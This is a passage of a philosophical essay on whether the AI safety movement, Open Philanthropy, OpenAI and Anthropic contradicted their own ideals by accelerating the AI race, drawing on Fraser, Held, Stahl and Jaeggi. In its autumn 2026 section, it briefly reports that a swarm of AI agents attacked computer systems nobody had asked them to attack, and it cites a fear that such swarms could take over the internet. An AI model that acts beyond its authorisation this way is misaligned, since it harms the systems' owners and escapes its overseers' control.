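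Fraser makes the argument for this view while replying to a different one, that we must treat society as an agent because otherwise we could not hold it responsible for things like climate change. She asks us to imagine a remote mountain that many people enjoy climbing. The climbers seldom meet and hardly coordinate, so together they are clearly not an agent. Over time they wear away the paths. No single climber makes a noticeable difference, so none is individually responsible for the erosion, but the climbers as a group are.

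This fits some of what happened in AI safety. Thousands of people wrote forum posts, ran student groups or recommended *Superintelligence* to a friend, and perhaps none of them made a noticeable difference to the race. But some people's individual actions did matter. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and Musk put his money and reputation behind OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Musk cannot say, as each climber can, that their own part made no noticeable difference.

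The philosopher Virginia Held argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that even strangers can share responsibility for failing to act. If passengers in a subway carriage watch one person attack another, and together they could easily stop it, they are to blame for doing nothing, because any reasonable person could see what to do. In a harder case, strangers find a man trapped in a collapsed building, but they cannot agree on how to help him, and he dies. Held thinks it would be unfair to blame them for not choosing a particular method, since the right one was not obvious. But they may be to blame for not organising themselves into a group that could choose.

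Held's argument is more uncomfortable for AI safety than Fraser's because it makes the field's main excuse, that its factions disagreed about what to do, a reason to blame it. Held could reply that people who believed everyone's life was at stake should have found a way to settle the disagreement. They were not strangers, and they had funders, conferences and years to work with. Alexander wrote in 2022 that when he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they would tell him that somebody else was working on it, or that it might be a secret.

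This argument has limits. Unlike the rescuers, the factions disagreed about aims as well as methods, and a vote would not have changed the losers' minds. A better-organised community might also have united behind building labs as quickly as possible.

Neither Fraser's argument nor Held's shows that a group has contradicted itself. Fraser's climbers would be just as responsible for wearing away the paths if they had never cared about them. If they all belonged to a society for protecting mountain paths, a critic could also call them hypocrites, but that charge would rest on what they professed and would need a separate argument. Similarly, Held's passengers should have stopped the attack whether or not they had ever spoken against violence. Both philosophers judge a group by what it caused or failed to prevent, which is external critique. A critic can use their arguments to blame the AI safety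 community for the race, but not to show that it was incoherent.

### What dissenters owe

If the community shares responsibility for the race, its members who always opposed the labs need to know what they owe as a result. They could protest, leave, or say that they owe nothing because they were right.

Alexander had mild protest in mind, such as glaring a little at friends who went to work on more powerful AI, or campaigning for regulation. He also gave reasons for holding back. Shame would mostly affect the companies that took safety most seriously, and the lead might pass to a company like Facebook that took it less seriously. The labs also paid for good safety research and gave researchers access to their latest models. A hostile campaign could turn other AI researchers against safety altogether.

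These reasons to think that protest might do harm may convince a dissenter, but someone who keeps quiet because of them has chosen a strategy and shares responsibility for how it turns out. The strategy also depends on guesses about timing. Alexander asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044, and admitted that he had made up the dates. He noted that if the choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might transform safety research.

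It is reasonable to ask more of people inside the labs. One LessWrong commenter argued that Anthropic's employees have an obligation to find out whether the company is working towards something very bad, and to speak up if its leaders lobby against regulation. Employees know more than outsiders do, and the company needs their work. The commenter acknowledged that some of them may already have done this.

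Others have protested before leaving. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, once estimated spending about 40% of a year and a half trying to reform effective altruism, found little support among its leaders, and came to think it would be better if the movement shut down. On leaving the Effective Altruism Forum, Habryka wrote of being sad to see "my own actions indirectly contribute to much harm". This is a good record by Held's standard, because Habryka tried to get the others to organise differently, which Held thinks the bystanders failed to do.

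Leaving, however, only stops a person from contributing further. It doesn't undo what they have already contributed, and it removes a critic from the community. If enough opponents of the labs leave, those who remain will agree with one another more, and it will be fairer to charge the community as a whole with contradicting its ideals.

A dissenter's claim to owe nothing depends on what they did as well as what they believed. Someone who campaigned for a pause and never helped a lab has a good claim. A career adviser who privately opposed the labs but steadily sent them graduates does not, and should at least tell the next graduate about those doubts.

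## The view that only particular organisations and funders can be charged

Unlike AI safety as a whole, a company or foundation has people with the authority to adopt a position for it on a particular date, and it can then spend its money consistently with that position or against it. Its board and charter make it a group agent in Fraser's sense, so the coherence requirement applies to it. If OpenAI's leaders publish a promise and later break it, they cannot reply that OpenAI is a loose collection of people who disagree.

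A critic still has to show that the organisation itself held the ideal when it acted, not just that outsiders hoped it would follow that ideal. The organisation may also have changed its mind for a good reason, or may think the danger is smaller than its critics do. The strength of these defences varies considerably between Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

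In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Critics saw the main funder of AI safety as paying for one of the competitors in the race to build advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from the partnership, and less from the work the money would fund. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed a larger arrangement in reply. It wanted to be close to one of the few companies or nonprofits that were trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society, were advancing the state of the art and employed leading researchers. It thought that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted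 this description best, and that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

Open Philanthropy therefore made the grant partly because OpenAI was at the frontier. It also wrote that it expected continued progress in AI to be good for society on the whole, despite the risks. A funder that thought it wrong to speed up AI could not consistently have given these reasons, but Open Philanthropy did not claim to hold that view. Its stated ideal was to reduce risk, so if the grant increased risk, it was a mistake, perhaps a terrible one, but it did not contradict that ideal.

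The personal ties between Karnofsky, the Amodeis and Christiano raise the separate problem of bias. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it explained the grant, and also disclosed that its advisers Dario Amodei and Christiano were both researchers at OpenAI. It said that it relied largely on its technical advisers' opinions to judge which labs mattered most, but it did not say whether these two had given an opinion on their own employer. Readers had reason to suspect bias, but a biased judgement can be consistent with the ideals of whoever makes it.

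The 2017 blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* said that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have gained a safety funder's public support instead.

This argument is awkward for the grant's later defenders, who have mostly played down the effect of the money. One of them, after going through messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, concluded that OpenAI would have existed anyway and would just have raised its next round of funding sooner. An objector replied by comparing funding to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of an impressive result. On those invented numbers, $30 million gives a lab with no other money about a 26% chance of success, but adds only about one percentage point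 for a lab that can already afford 300 draws. The defender may well be right that OpenAI had other sources of money, but a funder whose approval meant as much to people worried about AI would have been harder to find.

Little is public about what Karnofsky achieved on the board. One person recalled a colleague of Karnofsky's saying that the grant had led to good changes, but that a nondisclosure agreement prevented her from describing them. Karnofsky has since acknowledged that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. Someone could believe that and still support the grant if the influence was worth the lost time. Open Philanthropy set itself a similar test in 2017, when it planned to ask after three years whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk, or whether its own involvement was tangibly helping. Critics can fairly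 hold it to that test, and benefits that remain secret are weak evidence that it passed.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a much more definite ideal. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

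OpenAI has since competed hard with Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded to be more careful. That alone does not break the promise, which allowed OpenAI to compete until a safer rival was ahead of it and close to AGI. The Charter also says that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. And OpenAI would decide whether a rival was ahead, careful enough and close enough to AGI. A company that thinks it is the most careful, or about level with the leader, can always conclude that it need not step aside yet.

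OpenAI's board did consider merging with Anthropic during Altman's brief removal in 2023, according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, which summarises reporting on Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The directors also discussed making Amodei chief executive, which Helen Toner, then a director, called an option worth considering among difficult ones. But they were trying to resolve a leadership crisis, while the Charter's promise was meant for a rival close to building AGI.

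In April 2026 Altman published new principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* (2026). Desmarais compared them with the Charter in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026) and found that they don't mention stepping aside. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That might mean a joint pause, but it does not commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first. The old Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has withdrawn the promise to step aside or merely stopped mentioning it.

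If OpenAI has withdrawn its promise to step aside, a change of mind is only a partial excuse. Someone who withdraws a promise, unlike someone who revises a prediction, owes at least an explanation to the people who relied on it, and researchers may have chosen to work at OpenAI because of the Charter. Altman seems to accept such an obligation, because the new principles promise transparency about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. He explains that OpenAI had been nervous about publishing its language model GPT-2, but later decided that those fears were misplaced and that releasing systems step by step helps society adapt to them. He does not explain what happened to the promise to step aside.

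OpenAI still seems to believe in the danger that led to the promise. In September 2026 Altman publicly agreed that the industry had to slow down. OpenAI could reasonably defend dropping a promise designed to prevent a race if it no longer feared one, but that defence is hard to use while its leader still does.

Critics also point to OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, gives the shortened 2024 mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. However, OpenAI's 2018 Charter stated the mission in almost the same words, also without "safely", on the same page as the promise to step aside. The missing word is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI gave up an ideal.

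Some evidence also favours OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, cites court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. This suggests that safety still has some influence inside the company. But delaying its own model is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than helping a competitor build AGI.

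### Anthropic and the race

The charge against Anthropic depends on what its founders meant when they left OpenAI saying that they would put safety first. A company can put safety first and still build some of the most capable models, if it builds them carefully. Building them is harder to defend if the founders also meant that they would not drive the race to build more capable AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's original plan as a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would publish safety techniques that other companies could use, and its good practices would attract talented people, which would push rivals to copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He denies that the plan was to rush to build safe AI before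 others built unsafe AI, but admits that the plan works better for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

This account was written in hindsight by the person with the most to defend. If it is accurate, Anthropic never ruled out speeding up the field, but always treated it as a harm to weigh against the benefits. Releasing a frontier model would then contradict its ideal only if Anthropic thought the harms outweighed the benefits.

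Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this is a good bargain. Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence and to the top when it does the first in order to do the second. Amodei concedes that companies in second place also spread good practices, though less powerfully, so Anthropic could have given up some of its lead and kept some of its influence. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate. Someone who thought them good enough might accept the bargain, so this is a disagreement about how safe Anthropic is and doesn't show that the company has betrayed its own ideals.

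Another critic argues that Anthropic's founders were in effect moderate accelerationists from the start. Amodei led OpenAI's safety team until 2018, then led the work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He reportedly wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. In January 2020 he and several other future founders of Anthropic published "scaling laws", which describe how a model improves as its developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The critic thinks this showed competitors how to improve their own models. Amodei argued at the time that a lead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe before releasing them.

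All of this happened before Anthropic existed. If building GPT-3 violated an ideal, responsibility lies with OpenAI, or with Amodei and his colleagues as individuals. Their record suggests that by the time they founded Anthropic, they already thought careful people should be the first to build advanced AI. If so, they did not betray an earlier belief by starting another lab.

Nate Soares of MIRI judges Anthropic by its leaders' present views, which avoids this problem. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026, posted on LessWrong as So8res), he points out that leaders of AI companies admit a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, but say that they cannot stop it and can race more safely than their competitors. Soares is unsure whether this justifies building it, but he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power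 to change the circumstances. As an example of Anthropic's failure to do so, he cites a September 2026 television interview in which Amodei was asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

A lower estimate of the risk is a defence against the charge of contradiction. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) traces much of his disagreement with Amodei to their different estimates of the risk. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, apparently without much help from other countries. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China, so he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. If Amodei believes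 what he writes, he can keep building without violating his own ideals. But he has to use the same estimate everywhere. A company that stresses the danger when it asks for new laws and plays it down when asked why it is building the technology cannot defend itself with either estimate.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) tries to infer Anthropic's aims from its conduct. CA23 thinks Anthropic's "revealed strategy" is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. After that, it would push on to superintelligence and gamble on one decisive act to secure the world. CA23 doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead. If this is the strategy, Amodei's public account is misleading. But the method cannot show that Anthropic has betrayed its aims, because aims inferred from conduct will always agree with it.

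### A change of mind in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for this change of mind. Since roughly that summer, AI had become much better at helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

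Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Musk quickly agreed. OpenAI had said the month before that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Days earlier, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, the departing researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had accused them of "gambling with our lives".

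If Amodei's reasons are sincere, they are a good defence of what Anthropic did before 2026. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Someone who thought that in 2023 and released a model was not acting against a belief they formed three years later. The defence does not cover anything Anthropic has done since September, by which time Amodei had changed his mind.

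Both companies kept releasing models that autumn. Amodei had said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, so the releases did not plainly contradict him. But a slowdown that rules nothing out would be worth little. At the end of November, Anthropic announced more definite steps. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

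It is not hypocritical to support a rule for everyone while doing less alone. People can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money, and a company that waited 90 days by itself might fall behind. But this defence fits badly with the Race to the Top, which assumes rivals will feel pressure to copy a company that goes first. If Amodei is right about that pressure, Anthropic has more reason than most companies to try the longer wait itself.

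The investor Chamath Palihapitiya dismissed the September essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic's hands. Even if he was right about the motive, a company can profit from following its ideals without contradicting them. Anthropic would be inconsistent if it ignored its own conditions. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. As with OpenAI's promise to step aside, the company itself judges when the condition applies.

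### One funder, opposed strategies

Open Philanthropy has also supported MIRI, the organisation that now most wants to shut the labs down. In October 2017, seven months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The OpenAI grant was eight times as large.

A funder in this position may be hedging, which means funding two groups that work against each other because it does not know which will help. But uncertainty alone does not justify funding both. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that another careful lab would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, and a 40% chance that it would raise the risk by two. On average, the lab lowers the risk by 0.4 points, and a campaign that did nothing except stop the lab would remove that benefit.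 The funder's doubts are already included in the odds, so it should fund the lab and not the campaign. If the odds were reversed, it should fund only the campaign.

Funding both organisations makes sense when each does useful work that the other does not undo. MIRI was then studying how to make superintelligent machines safe, which could have helped whether or not OpenAI led the field. Open Philanthropy also said in 2017 that much of its other AI spending was meant to build a field that could handle many possible futures. The two grants therefore look like reasonable hedging. They would be harder to defend if MIRI had already been campaigning to shut down companies like OpenAI. A funder that kept paying both sides after they became opponents would need another reason, such as wanting to learn from their arguments which side was right.

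A portfolio of different bets needs an owner who chose them, and only a funder or another organisation can be that owner. This is an objection to defending the whole field as a portfolio, as people sometimes do.

### What no single organisation did

Suppose that Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic could all answer the charges against them. Open Philanthropy could say that it paid for influence over a lab it expected to matter. OpenAI could say that no safer rival had come close enough to AGI to trigger its promise to stop competing. Anthropic could say that it believed a careful competitor would raise everyone's standards. Even if each had followed its own ideals, AI safety's money and people would still have helped to speed up the race. No board voted for that outcome, so a critic who can charge only organisations could not charge any of them with it.

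Such a critic also loses track of people when they change jobs. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy while he worked at OpenAI, led the work on GPT-3 there and then co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. If charged over GPT-3, OpenAI can say that several of the people who built it have left, and Anthropic can say that it did not exist at the time.

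## The view that the shared practice is the right target

People who worried about superintelligence founded or backed three competing labs, though no organisation decided there should be three. A critic in the tradition of Hegel and Marx would look for the explanation in a shared practice, here the habits of warning, recruiting, funding and building that people in AI safety learn from one another. Alves (2025) defines a social practice as a set of coordinated actions that is socially constructed and intrinsically normative, meaning there are right and wrong ways to take part.

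Stahl separates practices from individual choices with the example of a friend who is late. Complaining about the lateness is not social criticism if the friend is just disorganised, but it is if the friend comes from a place where people customarily arrive later than they promised. Similarly, if Amodei started Anthropic for reasons peculiar to him, criticism of that choice applies only to him. But if people in AI safety taught one another that someone worried about AI who has the right skills should start a lab, a critic can examine that lesson too, even if some of them rejected it.

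### Hegel on unity, Marx on division

Immanent critique of society began with Hegel. In Stahl's account, Hegel thought that every form of knowledge includes its own rules for justifying claims, so the critic only has to apply those rules to the form of knowledge itself. When a form of knowledge fails this test, people revise it, which also changes its rules. The critic can then test the revised version by the new rules, and the process may never end.

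This view assumes that a practice is unified enough for its history to be a single process of self-correction. It is hard to see AI safety that way, because a campaigner who wants an international ban and an engineer who trains Claude are not revising a single view together. The objection from division is therefore a serious problem for a Hegelian critic.

Marx rejected Hegel's assumption. He thought that social practices reflect relations of domination, and that opposing interests, norms and self-descriptions divide them throughout. One group usually passes off its own view of the practice as impartial. A critic who follows Marx therefore doesn't need the participants to agree, and might be suspicious if they seemed to. *The Immanence Of Criticism* makes the related proposal that immanent critique should not depend on the assumption that participants share a single perspective.

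Marx also thought critics had to explain the contradictions they found. He called merely pointing them out "vulgar criticism", as earlier critics of Christianity had done when they objected that God could not be both one and three. A better critic would show how people came to believe in the Trinity.

By this standard, it is vulgar criticism to observe that some people in AI safety warn about superintelligence while others build it. A Marxian critic would ask why the same ideas keep producing both kinds of people. Perhaps the warning makes superintelligence look immensely powerful, and dangerous in careless hands. Someone who trusts no developer will conclude that nobody should build it, but someone who trusts their own judgement may conclude that they should build it first. Interests also help keep the two groups apart, since lab employees, unlike campaigners, have salaries and shares to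 lose.

Stahl points out that because Marx gave up Hegel's assumption, he could show only that a contradictory practice had to be overcome somehow, not what should replace it. Marx expected the working class to know what would be better, but Stahl replies that no such united class has ever existed. AI safety has no such group either. A critic who proves that the field's warnings and its labs work against each other has not shown whether the field should close the labs, tone down the warnings or campaign for a treaty.

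### Where to find a practice's norms

A critic of a divided practice still needs a norm to judge it by. Some critics start from how a community understands itself and look for implications its members have missed. Stahl calls this approach hermeneutic, or interpretive, and his main example is the political theorist Michael Walzer. Walzer thinks social criticism continues the everyday complaints of people who share a morality. The powerful use this morality to justify their position, so it has to describe society as better than it is, and critics can hold them to that description.

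Stahl objects that this works only where everyone accepts a single normative foundation, which he thinks is true of few modern practices. Members will also disagree about which self-description is the accepted one, and Walzer tends to side with the dominant one. In AI safety, that might well be the one favoured by the largest funders and employers. A critic following Walzer would then have to judge the labs by an account of AI safety that the labs had helped to write.

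Procyshyn, in a review of Stahl's book on immanent critique, complains that Stahl is uncharitable to fault Walzer for failing at something he never claimed to be doing. This is fair to Walzer, but it doesn't help a critic of AI safety, who still cannot rely on one accepted foundation.

Stahl prefers to look for norms in how people treat one another. He adapts an idea from the philosopher Robert Brandom that a community has a norm when each member accepts that every other member may criticise them for breaking it. Members also judge one another's criticisms, and object when these are unfair or too lenient. They may be unable to state the norm, or may state it wrongly. Stahl notes that sociologists often find subordinate groups repeating the dominant group's low opinion of their culture, while their solidarity with one another reflects quite different principles.

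Stahl reaches this account through Wittgenstein's puzzle about how anyone can follow a rule. A person's past behaviour cannot show which rule they are following, because infinitely many rules would fit it. Their own idea of the rule does not settle it either, since they would have to define the rule in words, and using those words correctly requires further rules. Stahl's solution is to look at whose corrections people accept.

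A critic could find AI safety's norms by looking at what people in the field criticise one another for and which excuses they accept. Suppose someone takes a job training more powerful models. If they tell friends in the field that they wanted the salary, the friends may disapprove, and the new employee may feel that the friends have a right to. If the employee says that someone less careful would otherwise have the job, some of the friends will accept this and others will at least argue with it. If such conversations are common, they are evidence of a norm that no organisation adopted. Amodei's long essays defending Anthropic's strategy may also be evidence, because they suggest that he thinks he owes his critics a justification. However, a chief executive has other reasons to publish essays, such as winning over regulators.

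Stahl's account also lets us decide who belongs to the practice without a membership list. People share the norm of carefulness if they accept one another's right to criticise them for being careless. This condition is demanding because everyone has to grant the right to everyone else. If lab leaders see campaigners only as a nuisance to manage, the two groups do not share the norm, and the objection from division applies again.

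A community's real norms can also be worse than the ones it professes. Stahl imagines a community that professes gender equality but never punishes people for treating women badly, and may even approve of it. He accepts that this community has a norm of discrimination. AI safety might likewise profess caution but give most of its jobs and prestige to people near the frontier. Someone who founded a lab would then be following the field's real norm, so a critic would have to show that something is wrong with the norm itself, rather than that the founder broke it.

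### Practices as attempts to solve problems

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, in *How to Derive Ought from Is*, offers a way to do this. She thinks that a concept such as "city" or "family" is a placeholder for a problem that people have been trying to solve. A city that has lost its public spaces still has houses, streets and a subway. Jaeggi calls it deficient rather than merely changed, because it is still meant to solve the problem but fails to.

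*Oppressive Forms of Life* (2024), a later article by Stahl, summarises the theory behind this. Jaeggi studies "forms of life", which are clusters of practices such as the nuclear family or the labour market. Susen stresses that these consist of practices more than of separate actions. Each form of life is an attempt to solve certain problems, but it also supplies the terms in which its members describe those problems. A critic therefore cannot just list problems from outside and check which ones the form of life has solved.

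The critic can examine whether people learn, for example by noticing that a solution is failing and revising both it and their idea of the problem. For Jaeggi, a form of life is in crisis when something is wrong with how it handles its problems and its own norms turn out to be impossible to fulfil. Her example, as Fraser retells it, is a society that expects people to earn a living and a place in the community through work, but whose labour market tends to create unemployment. Such a society fails if something systematically stops it from learning.

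AI safety is much narrower than a family or a labour market, and people can leave it more easily, but it is clearly an attempt to solve a problem. Its factions can work on the same problem while disagreeing about the solution. Their disagreement might even help them learn, as long as evidence that a solution has failed can change what people do.

### A norm that may defeat its purpose

Labs seem to have adopted from one another the norm that if dangerous AI is coming anyway, careful people should be at the frontier.

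Google's control of DeepMind was the kind of danger the norm applies to, and Musk and others responded by founding OpenAI. OpenAI then put Amodei and his colleagues in a similar position, and they responded by founding Anthropic. Each lab gave the founders of the next one more reason to think that dangerous AI was coming.

The norm can keep leading capable people to found new labs as long as they disagree about who is careful. If everyone had trusted DeepMind, the norm would have given nobody a reason to found OpenAI. The disagreement that was supposed to show that the field does not contradict its ideals may therefore have helped cause the race.

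Adding a lab does not always make things worse. Suppose that the existing lab has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first. The founders of a second lab expect theirs to have only a 10% chance, and think that either lab is equally likely to finish first. If competition changed nothing else, the second lab would reduce the overall risk to 15%. But competition may also make both labs hurry. If that adds more than five percentage points to each lab's risk, the second lab does more harm than good. In general, a new lab lowers the risk only if

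*h* < *p* × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where *h* is the risk added by the extra hurry, *p* is the new lab's chance of finishing first, *r*₁ is the risk if an existing lab finishes first and *r*₂ is the risk if the new one does, both before counting the extra hurry.

A third lab has less room for error. If its founders put the risk at 20% for each existing lab and 10% for their own, and expect a one-in-three chance of finishing first, founding it lowers the overall risk only if the extra hurry adds less than about 3.3 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same norm can be good advice for one founder and bad advice for the next. The founders also have to judge their own carefulness, which people easily overrate. If a new lab is no more careful than its rivals, any extra hurry makes founding it a mistake.

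Even if the labs did raise the risk, the norm would not be self-undermining in Fraser's strict sense, which requires that adopting a norm lead people to violate it. Three labs full of careful people would satisfy this norm. It would undermine itself in Fraser's sense only if competition made those people careless. The case better fits Stahl's description, on which norms become self-undermining when they prescribe behaviour that prevents a practice from achieving goals that are just as essential to it. Preventing catastrophe is surely such a goal for AI safety.

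In this sense, the charge requires that the founders acted on the norm, and not just out of ambition or rivalry. Their labs must also have added more danger through competition than they removed through care. And the pattern must come from the norm itself, since defenders of immanent critique look for flaws in a practice's basic structure, which small repairs would not fix. Three cases are weak evidence that the norm caused the pattern, especially when some of the same people were involved in more than one. A single quarrel or a persuasive founder could explain much of it.

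### Whether the race was inevitable

The usual reply is that rival labs would have arisen anyway. Google and Facebook employed leading AI researchers before OpenAI existed and had commercial reasons to compete. If the race would have been just as fast without any safety-minded founders, the norm did not cause it and so did not defeat its own purpose, though it might still have been useless.

This reply repeats an assumption already in the norm, that dangerous AI is coming anyway. People who act on that assumption can help to make it true. In a bank run, each depositor may be right that the bank will fail whatever they do, because the others are already withdrawing their money, but the bank would not have failed if they had all left their money in. Similarly, Anthropic's founders could reasonably think in 2021 that the race would go on without them, partly because other people had reasoned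 the same way in 2015. Inevitability is therefore a better defence of each founder than of the practice they shared.

The practice could still have a good defence if companies with no interest in safety would have competed just as hard. But that defence depends on how far safety-minded founders brought the race forward. More careful labs might be worth the loss of a few months, but a race brought forward by ten years would leave everyone ten fewer years in which to make AI safe. Nobody can rerun history without those founders, and the fact that other companies wanted powerful AI does not show how quickly they would have built it.

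People who defend labs by saying that the race was inevitable may contradict themselves if they also say that a lab can influence its rivals. If Anthropic can change its rivals' safety standards, as its Race to the Top strategy assumes, it can probably change their speed as well. A lab could in principle influence one without the other, but its defenders would need to explain how.

The labs are among the most capable in the world, so they very likely made some difference to the race. But the charge that the norm defeated its purpose depends on how large that difference was and whether it outweighed the good the labs did. The history shows how the mechanism could work, but it doesn't settle either question.

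### Whether a practice can be at fault

Even if the norm did make the race worse, Fraser would still deny that this makes the practice incoherent, any more than a cooling system makes a car engine incoherent. She also sees a problem with saying that a society "aims" at whatever it normally produces. On this definition, a society that normally produces unemployment cannot also aim to give everyone a place through work. Similarly, if AI safety normally produced new labs, then new labs would be its aim, and it would be achieving that aim.

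The critic can avoid this problem by talking about the aims of people in the field, who do want to prevent a catastrophe. The engine is also not a very close comparison, because its cooling system helps it to run by stopping it from overheating. If the charge is true, AI safety is more like an engine with a cooling fan that makes it overheat. That engine would be defective, though not irrational.

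Jaeggi defends the same distinction with the example of a piece of granite that crumbles. The stone is not at fault and could not have been otherwise, yet it is a bad piece of granite. If she is right, AI safety could be a deficient practice without being an agent or being to blame for anything. Its deficiency would be that it attracts the money and talented people available for preventing a catastrophe, and some of them help bring one closer.

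Fraser anticipates this move. Calling something bad of its kind does not establish that anyone should improve it. An assassin may know that she is a bad shot, but whether she should take shooting lessons depends on whether she should be an assassin. A critic of AI safety needs a further principle to get from "this practice is defective" to "people should change it".

Fraser presents immanent critics with a dilemma. They might appeal to a principle, such as that societies ought to be stable or that societies should not create expectations they cannot meet. If they do not claim that this principle has any authority, it does not matter that a society violates it. If they do, they have to explain where the authority comes from, and they have promised not to appeal to anything external.

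Stahl answers that people committed to a standard have at least some reason to follow it. Fraser disagrees. Suppose someone adopts, for no reason, a rule against wearing matching socks, and then notices that their socks match. They have no reason to take the socks off, because they could just as well give up the rule. In AI safety, a founder who broke an ideal would likewise be free to drop it, unless there was some independent reason to hold it.

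Another answer is that some norms are part of what a practice is. Chess players have to try to checkmate each other, because anyone not subject to that norm is not playing chess. Perhaps people in AI safety have to try to make AI safer for the same reason. Fraser replies with an argument from the philosopher David Enoch about a game just like chess except that each player tries to be checkmated. Someone with no reason to prefer chess to this game would do nothing wrong by trying to lose at chess. Similarly, a lab founder could say that the lab was never really doing AI safety, and the critic could not answer by citing the norms of AI safety alone.

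Some philosophers are trying to defend immanent critique against these arguments. Livia von Samson, whose doctoral thesis both Jaeggi and Fraser supervise, takes up the question in *Is Immanent Critique Possible?* (2025). She presented the paper in Berlin in 2024 at an event on constitutivism, the family of views that Enoch's argument was meant to refute. Jaeggi has recently answered that a concept such as "democracy" incorporates the results of past attempts to solve a problem, so a society that falls short of it does more than break a definition: it falls back below a level that people had already reached. This explains why people mind when a democracy decays, but Fraser could still ask why a society is obliged to stay at that level.

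O'Connor, in *The Mechanics of Critique*, replies to Fraser more directly. He agrees that critics should not model a society's faults on those of an irrational person. He thinks critique gets its force from the practical interests of the people living in a particular social system. On this view, workers can criticise capitalism by pointing to what it does to them, without having to show that it is incoherent. Fraser could ask why their interests should count, but that is much easier to answer than why a society should be coherent.

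A critic of AI safety can accept an external standard more easily than a critic of capitalism, who has to defend a contested idea of what society is for. Nearly everyone in AI safety already agrees that a catastrophe would be terrible. They do not think so just because they belong to the field, and they would be right even if the field did not exist. Fraser herself thinks the most promising course for immanent critics is to keep looking for practical contradictions without claiming to know where the authority of their method comes from.

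That would save the charge against the practice but also change it. The most serious fault would be that the practice made a catastrophe more likely, and the contradiction would explain how this happened. People could also be blamed for continuing the practice once they had good evidence of its effects. Their responsibility would depend on what they knew and whether they tried to change anything, so a founder in 2021 might be more to blame than one in 2010.

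### Whose reading of the norm counts

The critic also has to decide what the norm means. "Careful" can mean testing a model thoroughly before releasing it, as many people at the labs might say, or not building the model at all. In *Oppressive Forms of Life*, Stahl examines what happens to immanent critique when some members of a practice have more say than others over what its norms mean.

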